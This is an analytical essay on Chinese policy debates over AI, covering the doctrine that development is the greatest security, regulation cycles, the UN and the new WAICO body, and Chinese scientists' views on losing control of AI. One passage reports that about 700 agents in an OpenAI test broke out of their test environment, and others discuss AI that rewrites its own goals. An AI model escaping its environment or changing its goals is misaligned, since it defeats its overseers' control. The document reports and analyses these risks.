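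Officials with very different jobs can all appeal to the coordination of development and security. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called it a major principle of government at the start of an April 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. The article's title, *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (Chen, 2026), presents protecting growth as his ministry's job. In May 2025 the State Council published a white paper on national security, *新时代的中国国家安全*, with a section headed "put political security first" (坚持把政治安全摆在首位). Political security means above all the Party's hold on power. Nothing in the official doctrine allows a company to put that at risk for the sake of growth.

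Some economists and lawyers have been blunter. Zhang Ming of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told a conference of economists that "for a large developing country like China, development is the greatest security", according to Pearls and Irritations' *Deputy Director of CASS Institute of Finance warns against excessive security concerns*. Xi had said this about most Asian countries, but Zhang was speaking specifically about China, and about the economy rather than AI.

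A harsher, inverted version is "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全). Singer and Sheehan cite an analysis by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan that applies it to AI in its title, which they translate as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". They say the phrase is common in Party circles and use the title to illustrate how regulators relaxed their approach to generative AI in 2023.

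The rules that came out of that process, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), keep the balanced wording in Article 3, which gives development and *anquan* equal weight. Article 2 may matter more to a developer, because it exempts companies and laboratories that build generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The rules that restrict what a chatbot may tell people therefore do not apply to a company that trains a much more powerful model for its own use.

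### Why weakness looks more dangerous than speed

The case for putting development first begins with the belief that technological weakness invites coercion. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* connects this fear to the Century of Humiliation, when foreign powers used superior weapons to force open China's ports and take its territory. In 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described chip sales as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", an especially poor metaphor for a Chinese audience because it recalls the Opium Wars.

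The chip controls seem to confirm the belief, since Washington could withhold only what China couldn't make. But Chinese commentators also attribute American pressure to China's success. In Qi Xijia's September 2026 *Global Times* article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, experts said that Americans on both sides of the American debate were anxious because China was closing the gap. If they are right, catching up attracts coercion too. The belief makes more sense as a claim that development helps a country withstand pressure. A strong China would still face pressure, but it could make its own chips or withhold minerals that its rival needs.

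Growth is also supposed to keep society stable. This was a simple argument for Deng, because new factories in the 1990s needed workers. Today some Chinese economists hope AI will make up for an ageing population, but others doubt that ordinary people will benefit. According to Daniel Fu's *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (2025), Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, says technological progress has no trickle-down effect on employment. Matt Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, thinks these fears have spread from the public to senior officials, who now also worry about the public's anxiety. If AI destroys jobs faster than it creates them, faster development could make the country less stable, and the doctrine would lose one of its main justifications.

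The argument bears most directly on talks with Washington in its claim that whoever leads when governments write the rules can write them to suit itself, and may leave everyone else stuck in second place. Yao of Fudan University, in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (2025), says the world can't accept a situation "in which the fastest innovators dictate the rules by default". Yao wants China to pursue development and security with "two hands, both strong", and favours dialogue with developed countries about the risks.

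After Amodei's September essay, Zhu Youping, a researcher at China's State Information Center, explained how this could happen between companies. Once safety standards become a condition of entering the industry, the cost of complying rises, and Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can afford it but small teams and open-source projects can't. HKCNA's *美三巨頭齊喊AI刹車，是真怕出事還是怕別人上車？* (2026), which reports this argument, concludes that American bosses who call for a slowdown are half afraid of an accident and half hoping to shut out competitors. As evidence that an accident is a real possibility, it reports that about 700 agents in OpenAI's July test broke out of their test environment and carried out more than 17,000 operations.

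A common ceiling on capability would let Chinese developers catch up, so not every limit would keep the follower behind. A follower that expects to lose an open race might even prefer such a ceiling. Gao and Zhu Youping don't discuss this possibility, perhaps because they doubt that Washington would ever offer one.

### What this leaves to discuss with Washington

Someone who accepts this reasoning can still talk to the Americans about many things. Exchanging test methods or reporting accidents takes a Chinese developer very little time, while an agreement not to build something could keep China from catching up. The Hong Kong panel divided the subject in roughly this way. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute that studies AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. Gong also wanted companies to have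 a legal duty to report incidents, and urged the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident, Kanchwala reports. The model was civil aviation, which has kept innovating under strict safety rules.

Gao said regulators shouldn't hold back AI "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*), but made an exception for systems that can exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals, which regulators could restrict. So even a speaker who puts development first would accept a limit on capability, and this one covers much of what people mean by loss of control.

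The rule would be hard to apply. Xue Lan, who moderated the panel, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the boundaries they have set for it. If the rule took effect only once a system had rewritten its goals, it would be too late. To apply it earlier, regulators would need to test models during training and stop the ones that came too close to rewriting their goals, which would start to look like the slowdown that Gao rejected.

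For now the American government is not asking Beijing for a moratorium on AI development. Before the September 2026 summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. Neither government agreed to slow anything down (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The same month Mike Johnson, speaker of the US House of Representatives, said a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge over China. Each government cites the danger of falling behind the other, and in doing so strengthens the other's argument.

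Chinese opinion outside the government is less settled than Gao's remark suggests. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) describe scepticism about a slowdown but not outright rejection. They note that official attacks on Amodei's essay mostly responded to its claims about China and said little about slowing down. In private conversations with them, some influential people in China's AI policy community expressed interest in a slower pace as one possible response to frontier risks. Private remarks to American researchers are weak evidence of what anyone would say at a meeting in Beijing, but they do show that some people still consider a slowdown an open question despite the doctrine.

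Xie (2026) covered the Hong Kong forum for Xinhua in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* without mentioning Gao, Gong or the calls for a slowdown, so Chinese readers could easily have missed the whole argument. The report focuses on cooperation between universities and Hong Kong's value as a meeting place.

### Does policy follow the leadership's confidence?

Singer and Sheehan think China's treatment of AI companies moves in cycles, which suggests that its leaders don't always put growth ahead of control. Leaders loosen the rules and use technology to boost the economy when they feel that China is technologically weak, then tighten ideological and political control when they feel it is strong. The state of the economy also matters, since healthy growth makes it easier for the government to withstand the effects of damaging its own companies.

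| Period | Sense of technological position | Economy | Policy on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident, with Chinese companies leading in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI |
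| Since early 2025 | Confident again after DeepSeek | Weak | Mixed |

The years before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 fit this account fairly well. During the crackdown, officials halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. They began to ease off after ChatGPT appeared. The draft rules of April 2023 would still have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of everything in their training data, which no company could do, but by July the regulators had given way on much of this. *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (Jia and Wang, 2023) points out that the final version came out the day after Premier Li Qiang publicly encouraged the big technology companies.

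ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the Cyberspace Administration published its harshest draft five months later. If a sense of weakness drives policy, it was slow to affect the regulator, which changed the text only after scholars and companies pushed back. Singer and Sheehan say the agency was following its usual approach. That is probably true, but it means bureaucratic habit and lobbying explain part of what happened.

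They also offer a different explanation for the softer treatment of chatbots. A chatbot answers each user separately, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan reaches one person, while a social media post can reach millions. Officials who understood this could have treated chatbots more leniently even if they did not think China was behind the United States.

DeepSeek provided a better test, because technological confidence rose while the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan call this the first time since 2017 that the two had moved in opposite directions, but their own figures suggest an earlier case. From 2017 to 2020, China thought it was behind in AI while its economy was growing at a healthy rate, and it chose light regulation. If technological confidence drove that choice, controls should have tightened after January 2025.

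Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's managers, and some of the company's staff handed in their passports. In March 2025 regulators adopted rules requiring companies to label AI-generated content. But the government was also urging hospitals, factories and local officials to use AI as widely as possible, and by December 2026 China still had no comprehensive AI law. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (February 2026) described companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek as having to move quickly while meeting strict requirements.

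This mixture doesn't refute the account, but it doesn't support it much either, since Singer and Sheehan had said the period could go either way. How to read the evidence also depends on what counts as control. Taking engineers' passports restricts the engineers, but it seems meant to keep Chinese know-how from leaking abroad. That protects China's technological position, in line with the development doctrine. Labelling rules are a clearer example of the government controlling information.

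If the cycle is real, American chip controls that keep China behind would make Beijing less willing to accept limits on frontier AI, because a leadership that feels secure in its technology is more willing to restrain its own companies. However, Singer and Sheehan were mostly writing about domestic regulation, and Beijing can more easily accept restraint it chooses for itself than restraint it has promised to Washington.

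### Zeng Yi's case for slowing down

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the most direct Chinese argument against putting speed first. In February 2026, China Daily published excerpts from his conversation with a *People's Daily* commentator in *Superintelligence development* (2026). He concluded that developers should accept some delay and make the technology safe first, because rushing for quick results could put humanity in an "irreversible and perilous situation".

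Zeng separates ordinary AI from superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every respect. With ordinary AI, engineers can handle leaks of private data and false information by attacking their own models, repairing them and testing them again. People might not understand a superintelligent system's reasoning, however, and if its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could turn a small error into a catastrophe. Zeng expects the current method of training models on human feedback to fail with superintelligence, presumably because people can't reliably grade what they don't understand. He wants safety to come first even when safeguards might make a model less capable, and he says the countries with advanced AI, which include China, have a greater duty to prevent reckless development.

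Zeng and Gao mainly disagree about which mistake a country can recover from. A country that falls behind can work harder and catch up, as China did after ChatGPT, but nobody can undo the release of a hostile superintelligence. A supporter of the development doctrine could answer that self-improving AI may make a lead permanent, so falling behind would also be irreversible. That answer is strongest if superintelligence is close, which is also when Zeng's warning is most urgent. In that case, it matters a great deal whether the two leading countries can slow down together. Zeng calls for an effective international institution but doesn't explain what China should do if the United States does not slow down.

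His own remedy is also speculative. He wants superintelligent systems to develop empathy and altruism by themselves, but doesn't say how anyone would check whether they had.

Other Chinese critics avoid setting safety against growth. *Avoiding catastrophic risks for healthy development of AI*, published in June 2023, after the first international open letter asking for a pause, argues that such appeals seek steady and healthy development. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, proposes ways to prevent an AI "Chernobyl" in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025), including safety thresholds, planning for the worst case and backup systems that can tolerate failure. The comparison should worry anyone who cares about growth, because the Chernobyl accident damaged the prospects of nuclear power far beyond the Soviet Union.

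In mid-November 2026 even *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. The article did not call for slowing AI development. The Party's theorists can apparently now agree with Zeng about the danger without accepting his proposals for dealing with it.

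### Dong Ting on who gets to define the greatest risk

Zeng and Gao each name what they consider the greatest risk, but Dong Ting, the CISS fellow who later proposed a consultation channel for deepfakes, doubts that anyone can settle the question. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) asks why scientists and officials meet and agree that AI could threaten human survival, then compete as before. Dong argues that countries and companies also compete over how to define the risk.

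In Dong's account, Americans talk about existential risks from frontier models, which makes Silicon Valley's companies both the source of the danger and the experts one must consult about it. Europeans talk about ethics, where they have experience as regulators. Dong applies the same analysis to China, which is unusual for an article first published in a Chinese state newspaper, and says that when Beijing calls AI safety a "global public good", it is also challenging Western dominance. Dong doesn't mention the claim that falling behind is the greatest danger, but it fits the same pattern, because it suits ministries that want larger budgets and companies that want fewer rules.

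Dong does not dismiss the dangers, and still wants technical research, emergency plans and international cooperation. But Dong gives up on a single global agreement and proposes "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try different rules and learn from one another. This would work well for labelling or copyright, where a country can change a bad rule, but poorly for loss of control, where one country's failed experiment could harm all the others.

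Dong's explanation of why warnings fail to unite people also has a gap. The essay cites nuclear weapons as a danger that everyone could measure, yet the United States and the Soviet Union still built tens of thousands of them. Agreeing about a danger doesn't stop rivals from racing, as Qi Haotian also argues.

### Which kind of development?

Several prominent Chinese scientists and officials think the country has put too much faith in large models. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complains that enthusiasts promise too much on the basis of isolated successes, ignoring the conditions that produced them. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to build general AI, calls the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance" (表面热闹，实质混乱). Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, said in April 2025 that large models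 were still a long way from being real tools of production. Daniel Fu, who collected these remarks, calls such scepticism the prevailing view among Chinese experts. The survey he cites predates the first Chinese chatbot, so it can't support the claim for later years.

In July 2025 Xi raised a different kind of doubt, asking officials whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He was worried about waste and duplication, which a government can cut while still trying to lead the world.

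If the sceptics are right, both sides of the argument over speed have exaggerated, because China would lose little by trailing in large models and those models would not become superintelligent. But AI has advanced a great deal since the sceptics spoke. The panellists at the Hong Kong forum agreed that the industry was already dealing with AI that helps build its own successors. By then, Sun's agency had guided work on a safety framework that warned of the same thing.

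Di Dongsheng of Renmin University in Beijing, who often exchanges views with government planners, bases a strategy on this kind of doubt. In a September 2025 essay, translated as *China's AI Strategy* (Di), he says American developers believe a general model will one day have a moment of enlightenment and become godlike, and he compares them to Daoists seeking immortality. He compares Chinese companies to skilled craftsmen because they improve AI for mines, ports and hospitals one task at a time. Di suspects that superintelligence may never arrive. He expects the AI bubble to peak between 2026 and 2030 and then burst.

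Di would therefore judge China's success by how many people use its AI. Chinese companies give away open models that others can build on, which undercuts American companies that charge for closed ones. He likens this to Mao Zedong's civil war strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside" (农村包围城市), in which the Communists built strength in rural areas before taking the cities. He wants Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI early.

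Di's view of development might leave more room for an agreement with Washington than Gao's. A country that doesn't believe in superintelligence gives up little by promising not to build it, and could still sell useful software. Di doesn't make this argument, and it has a limit. An agreement that left Chinese models well behind the best American ones would hurt their sales, since developers abroad chose DeepSeek partly because it came close to those models.

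He is also much more pessimistic about society than most believers in growth. He thinks that AI, unlike earlier machines, will destroy jobs without creating many new ones, and that it may divide society into people who control it and people who are controlled by it. He still wants China to move quickly into the countries between China and the United States, with what he calls a "land-grabbing" (跑马圈地) mentality, and to accept losses if necessary. Many of these are developing countries that China describes as partners when it speaks at the United Nations.

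## The preference for the United Nations and the Global South

Many Chinese officials and scholars want the main rules on AI to come from the United Nations. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group that includes China, Russia and India, likewise backed the UN's core role in AI in September 2025 (GMT8 Press, 2025). Each member of the UN General Assembly has one vote, however many AI researchers it has, and none has a veto. Most members are developing countries, and China has good relations with many of them. Chinese diplomats call these countries the Global South and say they speak with and for them.

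Chinese supporters of a UN process also expect a different agenda there. American negotiators tend to worry about dangerous models, while many governments in Africa and Southeast Asia want access to useful ones. A UN process would also guard against a private deal between the United States and China that other countries would have to accept. Cai Cuihong's condition that developing countries help make the rules has the same purpose. China also has a self-interested reason to avoid a private deal, since it would probably favour the side with more chips.

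### The argument about access

Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent version of the argument in *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance"), a review that Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance prepared for the July World AI Conference. They see an emerging "intelligence divide" (智能鸿沟) adding to the older gap in internet access. In 2023, 93% of people in high-income countries were online, compared with 27% in low-income ones. Of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, only about 1,500 have enough digital text to train models at scale.

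Language also affects the price of using AI, because companies charge by the token, a small piece of text. A common English word is usually one token, but a model trained on little Thai, Swahili or Amharic may split the equivalent word into several tokens, or more than ten. A business in Tanzania could therefore pay several times as much as an American one to ask the same question. Yao and colleagues blame mainstream Western models, though a Chinese model trained on little Swahili could have the same problem.

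They call developing countries "rule-takers", because the European Union, the United States and the G7 group of rich democracies have written most of the existing rules. A debate about access to AI also suits China, whose companies give away capable models. Ugandan developers built a model for 31 local languages on Alibaba's Qwen 3, and Singapore's national AI programme replaced Meta's Llama with Qwen in its model for Southeast Asian languages. A debate about loss of control suits Beijing less, because it has to explain what its own companies may not build.

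### From principles to projects

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a year after the first broad American chip controls. It is a statement of China's position, so no other government had to sign it. In the Foreign Ministry's Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), Beijing opposes "exclusive groups" (排他性集团) that obstruct other countries' AI development. It also opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to cut supply chains. The text doesn't name the United States, but most readers would probably have understood these as criticisms of it.

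The Initiative also covers safety. China asks for tests that sort AI systems by level of risk and for caution in military uses, especially by major powers. It wants companies that sell AI abroad to obey local law, and it opposes using AI to interfere in another country's politics. China was surprisingly cautious about institutions. It supported discussing an international AI governance body within the UN framework but did not propose creating one.

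In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries, particularly developing ones, build their capacity in AI. Yao and colleagues report that it passed by consensus and that 143 of the 193 members sponsored or co-signed it. This is good evidence that governments want help with AI. It is weaker evidence of support for China's other positions, because Assembly resolutions of this kind only make recommendations, and the United States could let this one pass without having to sell chips to anyone.

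The training that followed has been modest. China's third workshop on AI capacity-building, in Shanghai in October 2025, had 38 participants from 21 countries. A Chinese weather-warning system called Mazu has spread further and by April 2026 was running in seven countries, including Pakistan and Solomon Islands.

Premier Li Qiang went further at the World AI Conference in July 2025. According to CGAIG, he called for a new international organisation, and the conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes the plan as a call for laboratories, safety assessments and datasets. Yao and colleagues reviewed its first year and counted a wide range of projects as progress, including Tencent's plan to spend more than $150 million on cloud services in Saudi Arabia and Huawei's agreement to train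 20,000 young Peruvians. Companies do much of this work, and they had commercial reasons to do it without the Action Plan. Yao and colleagues concede that some of the projects are still unproven.

### A new organisation in Shanghai

The organisation Li proposed took a year to get started. The proposal failed to win formal approval in 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among them. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of the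 month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, which do not include the United States.

That is far fewer than the 143 countries that backed the 2024 resolution. A government risks almost nothing by sponsoring a resolution, but joining a Chinese-led organisation may annoy the United States.

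China's National People's Congress Standing Committee (2026) ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, before any other member. Three days later the foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, was still talking about preparations and about turning WAICO into a working body, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Guo promised that it would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for the Global South. WAICO had not yet produced any results when the state newspaper Economic Daily, in *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), presented the quick ratification as proof of China's commitment.

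WAICO's job seems to be coordination. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says WAICO is meant to promote cooperation and keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It mentions no voting rules and no power to inspect laboratories or punish members. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists more specific functions: harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source AI. When China proposed the organisation, the diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said it would start with technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Such guidelines could matter a great deal to a company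 that wants to sell AI in 38 countries, but they wouldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

WAICO also fits awkwardly with Beijing's own arguments. In 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes China, Russia, India and Brazil, called the UN the core of global AI governance and opposed fragmentation and duplication. A year later China founded WAICO outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made this less embarrassing by attending the launch and calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

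Speed may be one reason to work outside the UN. UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under a consensus rule, which lets a few countries block an agreement. Lu Chuanying and colleagues (2023), in *建构人工智能发展的国际规则*, a report for the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, urged China to help secure a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. In July 2026, Yao and colleagues reported that the talks had still produced nothing binding.

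### The UN's own bodies, and the summits

The UN now has two bodies on AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, many of them from Asia, Africa and South America, that assesses the evidence for governments. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss how to respond. The Dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva in July 2026 and considered the panel's early work. Yao and colleagues expect a more detailed report and a meeting in New York in 2027.

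Wong and Fedasiuk report that China supports both bodies, and that a vice minister of science and technology used a UN meeting on 5 May 2026 to promote China's part in shaping the UN's work. But China can't claim to have created them. Yao and colleagues introduce the two bodies in one chapter straight after China's 2024 resolution, which suggests that the resolution led to them, but in another chapter they trace them to a UN advisory group's report and to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024.

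The panel could help the two leading powers as well as the countries that lack AI. Qi Haotian argued that governments cooperate more easily on dangers they can both identify. An American official who distrusts a Chinese laboratory's findings, or a Chinese official who distrusts Anthropic's, might accept the same findings from 40 scientists whom neither official chose.

Chinese scholars have been warier of summits hosted by Western governments. A month before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Lu and colleagues suspected Britain of wanting an international AI regulator in London and of using the meeting to strengthen joint leadership with the United States. China attended anyway and signed the declaration. It also attended the Paris summit in February 2025 and signed the closing statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. By then the agenda had moved towards the subjects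 Beijing prefers. Yao and colleagues describe the Paris summit and the 2026 summit in India as turning from safety to development, innovation and investment. Western governments' declining interest in writing safety rules was one reason why, by 2026, there was less cause to fear that they would use the summits to set those rules among themselves.

### Is AI like nuclear weapons?

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, who teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the nuclear analogy trap", 2025). People who want Washington and Beijing to settle the rules for AI often make this comparison, because two superpowers learned to manage nuclear weapons. Su and Jia are responding to Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who looked to nuclear arms control for ways to prevent an AI arms race, and to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants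 to restrict the spread of powerful models.

One error, which Su and Jia call the "disruptive technology" mistake, is to group nuclear technology and AI together because each stood out from everything else in its time. Knowing that a technology is exceptional doesn't help a regulator predict how it will spread or fail, and the two differ greatly in both respects.

| | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
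| Development | Secret, closely controlled laboratories, with a few defined uses | Relies heavily on open-source work, with uses that nobody can list in advance |
| Risk | Regulators know what the danger is but not always where it is ("information asymmetry") | Nobody can say in advance what the danger is or where it will appear ("common ignorance", 共同无知) |
| Control | A central authority guards materials and facilities | Many overlapping institutions and national rules |

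They think AI spreads more like solar power and suggest food safety as one model for regulating it. Treating AI like a bomb would push research into secrecy and make governments hostile to open-source models.

The "Cold War" mistake is political. The United States and the Soviet Union led two blocs that barely traded with each other, and they could negotiate a treaty and then bring other countries into it. China and the United States depend on each other economically, and many other governments and companies now influence AI. Su and Jia also accuse American hawks of deliberately choosing the Cold War comparison to win support for a tougher China policy.

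Their best argument is that an agreement between the two leading countries could speed up the race among the others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and asked all other countries not to acquire any. A government that expects a similar treaty on AI has a reason to build as much as it can before the rules take effect.

The argument that AI is too dispersed for two powers to control is stronger for ordinary AI than for frontier models. Yao and colleagues note that Europe released only three notable models in 2024, far fewer than either the United States or China. As long as the most capable models come from those two countries, a promise by both would cover much of the danger. But Su and Jia are right that nobody can recall a model once a company has published it.

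Su and Jia's article also supports the UN less clearly than one might expect. In 2023 UN Secretary-General Guterres suggested a body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the article's objections to copying nuclear controls apply to that proposal as much as to a deal between Washington and Beijing. Su and Jia don't oppose cooperation between the two countries, and they complain that Cold War comparisons make it harder. Most of their criticism doesn't apply to the hotline that Dong Ting admires, because two armed rivals need a quick way to explain an accident whatever technology caused it.

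### Does the UN campaign serve Chinese influence?

Wong and Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute in Washington think China's diplomacy at the UN and elsewhere helps Chinese companies win markets. China submitted 505 proposals to the two main international standards organisations in 2025. Since 2017 Chinese firms have made investments or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries. A ministry that runs on Huawei equipment and listens to Chinese consultants may copy Chinese rules because that is easiest.

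Chinese companies already comply with those rules. An American company would have to build a separate model for each such market, stay out, or censor its model's answers. The censorship starts with the training data. A Chinese standard requires developers to sample 4,000 items from each source and reject the source if more than 5% of the sampled items contain "illegal and negative" information. Wong and Fedasiuk compare the likely result to Google's experience in China, where it censored its search results for four years and then left in 2010.

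They show convincingly that China makes many proposals and builds a lot of infrastructure, but they have much less evidence that other countries are adopting its content rules. Their closest examples are joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, but a technical standard doesn't necessarily bring censorship. They also acknowledge that China's engagement may have been "more performative than substantive".

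Chinese officials answer this kind of criticism by saying that Washington is the one shutting others out. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Xi said in Shanghai that AI should not be one country's "solo performance". Officials at a government press conference in June, covered by CGTN (2026), presented WAICO as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. Chinese commentary summarised in *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts an open, inclusive Chinese path with an American one built around export controls. Yao and colleagues add that Chinese projects should not require a partner to break with another camp or to have a particular political or regulatory system.

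This is a reasonable reply to the charge of coercion if the contracts match the principle. It doesn't answer the charge of dependence, because a country can become dependent without any such clause. Yao and colleagues explain, in their discussion of big technology platforms, that a country that commits early to one company's system finds it expensive to leave. They don't apply this to Cambodia, where a cloud service for ministries and banks runs on Huawei's software.

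Some Chinese scholars are also frank about wanting influence. Lu and colleagues accuse the United States, Britain and the Netherlands of trying to monopolise the "leading role" (主导权) in making international rules, then use the same term later in their report when they advise China to strive for that role. Yao and colleagues write that both China and the United States try to settle rules at home first and then draw other countries into their own systems. Wong and Fedasiuk would probably agree. They recommend that Washington take part in the international bodies it has neglected, which Chinese supporters of the UN would have little reason to oppose.

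### Asking for both

Most of the scholars who favour the UN also want talks with Washington. In 2023 Lu and colleagues recommended making the UN the "main stage" for AI governance, and in the same recommendations proposed dialogues with the United States and Britain on AI safety and stability. One reason they gave for talking to the leading technological powers was to prevent misjudgement.

Yao and colleagues call the UN the "main channel" (主渠道). But their list of what governments should do together about dangerous AI starts with official dialogue. They want to continue the Chinese-American government talks and make AI a core subject of communication between major powers. A stronger UN framework comes next, followed by technical cooperation, Track 2 talks and help for the Global South.

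They recommend this despite a dim view of American policy. The published review states that view twice, in what look like two drafts of the same paragraph. The first and harsher draft says Washington and its allies are imposing a "blockade" (封锁) and forming "de-Sinicised" (去中国化) technology circles. The second replaces "blockade" with "management" (管理) and "de-Sinicised" with "self-reliant" (自主化). An editor may have softened the paragraph for an international conference and left the original in by mistake.

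The authors want both UN and US-China talks for practical reasons. In their judgement, the UN is short of resources, slow to carry out decisions and limited in its ability to coordinate great powers, so it works best as a place to bring countries together and build their skills. It is too slow to help two governments find out whether a cyberattack was an accident. Because Trump rejects global rules, a UN agreement would also have little effect on American companies for now. But the United States and China can't decide by themselves what developing countries such as Uganda need from AI.

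The two routes could still conflict over open models, since the American aim of keeping powerful AI from terrorists may mean not publishing it. China has told developing countries since 2023 that it wants to share open-source technology, and WAICO is supposed to support this. If Beijing agreed with Washington to withhold China's best models, countries building on Qwen could fairly complain that it had made the kind of private bargain it had warned them about. Refusing for their sake would mean rejecting one of the few restraints that might keep the most dangerous tools from people who would misuse them.

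## Whether Chinese scientists and companies see the same dangers

Chinese laboratories would have to carry out any agreement to slow down or withhold dangerous AI models, so it matters whether the people who run them believe in the danger. Several of China's most senior AI scientists say they do, and some said so years before Xi spoke of losing control. Companies have been slower. DeepSeek published a policy on the most serious risks, including loss of control, on 3 December 2026.

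### Three scientists on machines they may not control

In 2015 Huang Tiejun of Peking University wrote an article about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental obstacle to building one and hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people, but said it remained to be seen whether humanity would meet "angels or devils". Huang later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Logogram traces his views and those of two other prominent scientists.

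In 2021, Huang and six co-authors published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do anything a human mind can. They worried that people can't interpret the models, that algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and that a machine might develop a "consciousness" nobody could control. Logogram finds this close to how Western researchers divide up the problem, but thinks the paper is muddled. It uses "consciousness" sometimes for a humanlike way of learning that the team wants machines to have, and sometimes for a tendency to evade human control.

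Huang signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. In a mid-2025 interview he still spoke well of the letter, but said the right response to a sharp spear was a stronger shield. He has also called for investing as much in handling risks as in development, though he doubted this would happen. His academy has produced little safety research.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has put more resources into the problem. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which progress should follow a 45-degree line on a graph of a model's capability against its safety. Taken literally, the rule would require a laboratory to slow down whenever its safety work fell behind, but there is no agreed unit for either axis. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, had published a similar graph shortly before, and Logogram suspects that it influenced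 Zhou.

Zhou's laboratory has one of China's largest and best groups of safety researchers. Zhou says the field should move from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI", with safety built in from the start. Logogram is unconvinced by the main example of this approach, a model called SafeWork-R1, because its training looks much like that of other advanced models.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who helped found AI research in China in 1978, was worried before ChatGPT existed. He told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines became about as clever as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that engineers can't reliably control neural networks. At the time he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons, and thought deepfake fraud was a more pressing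 problem.

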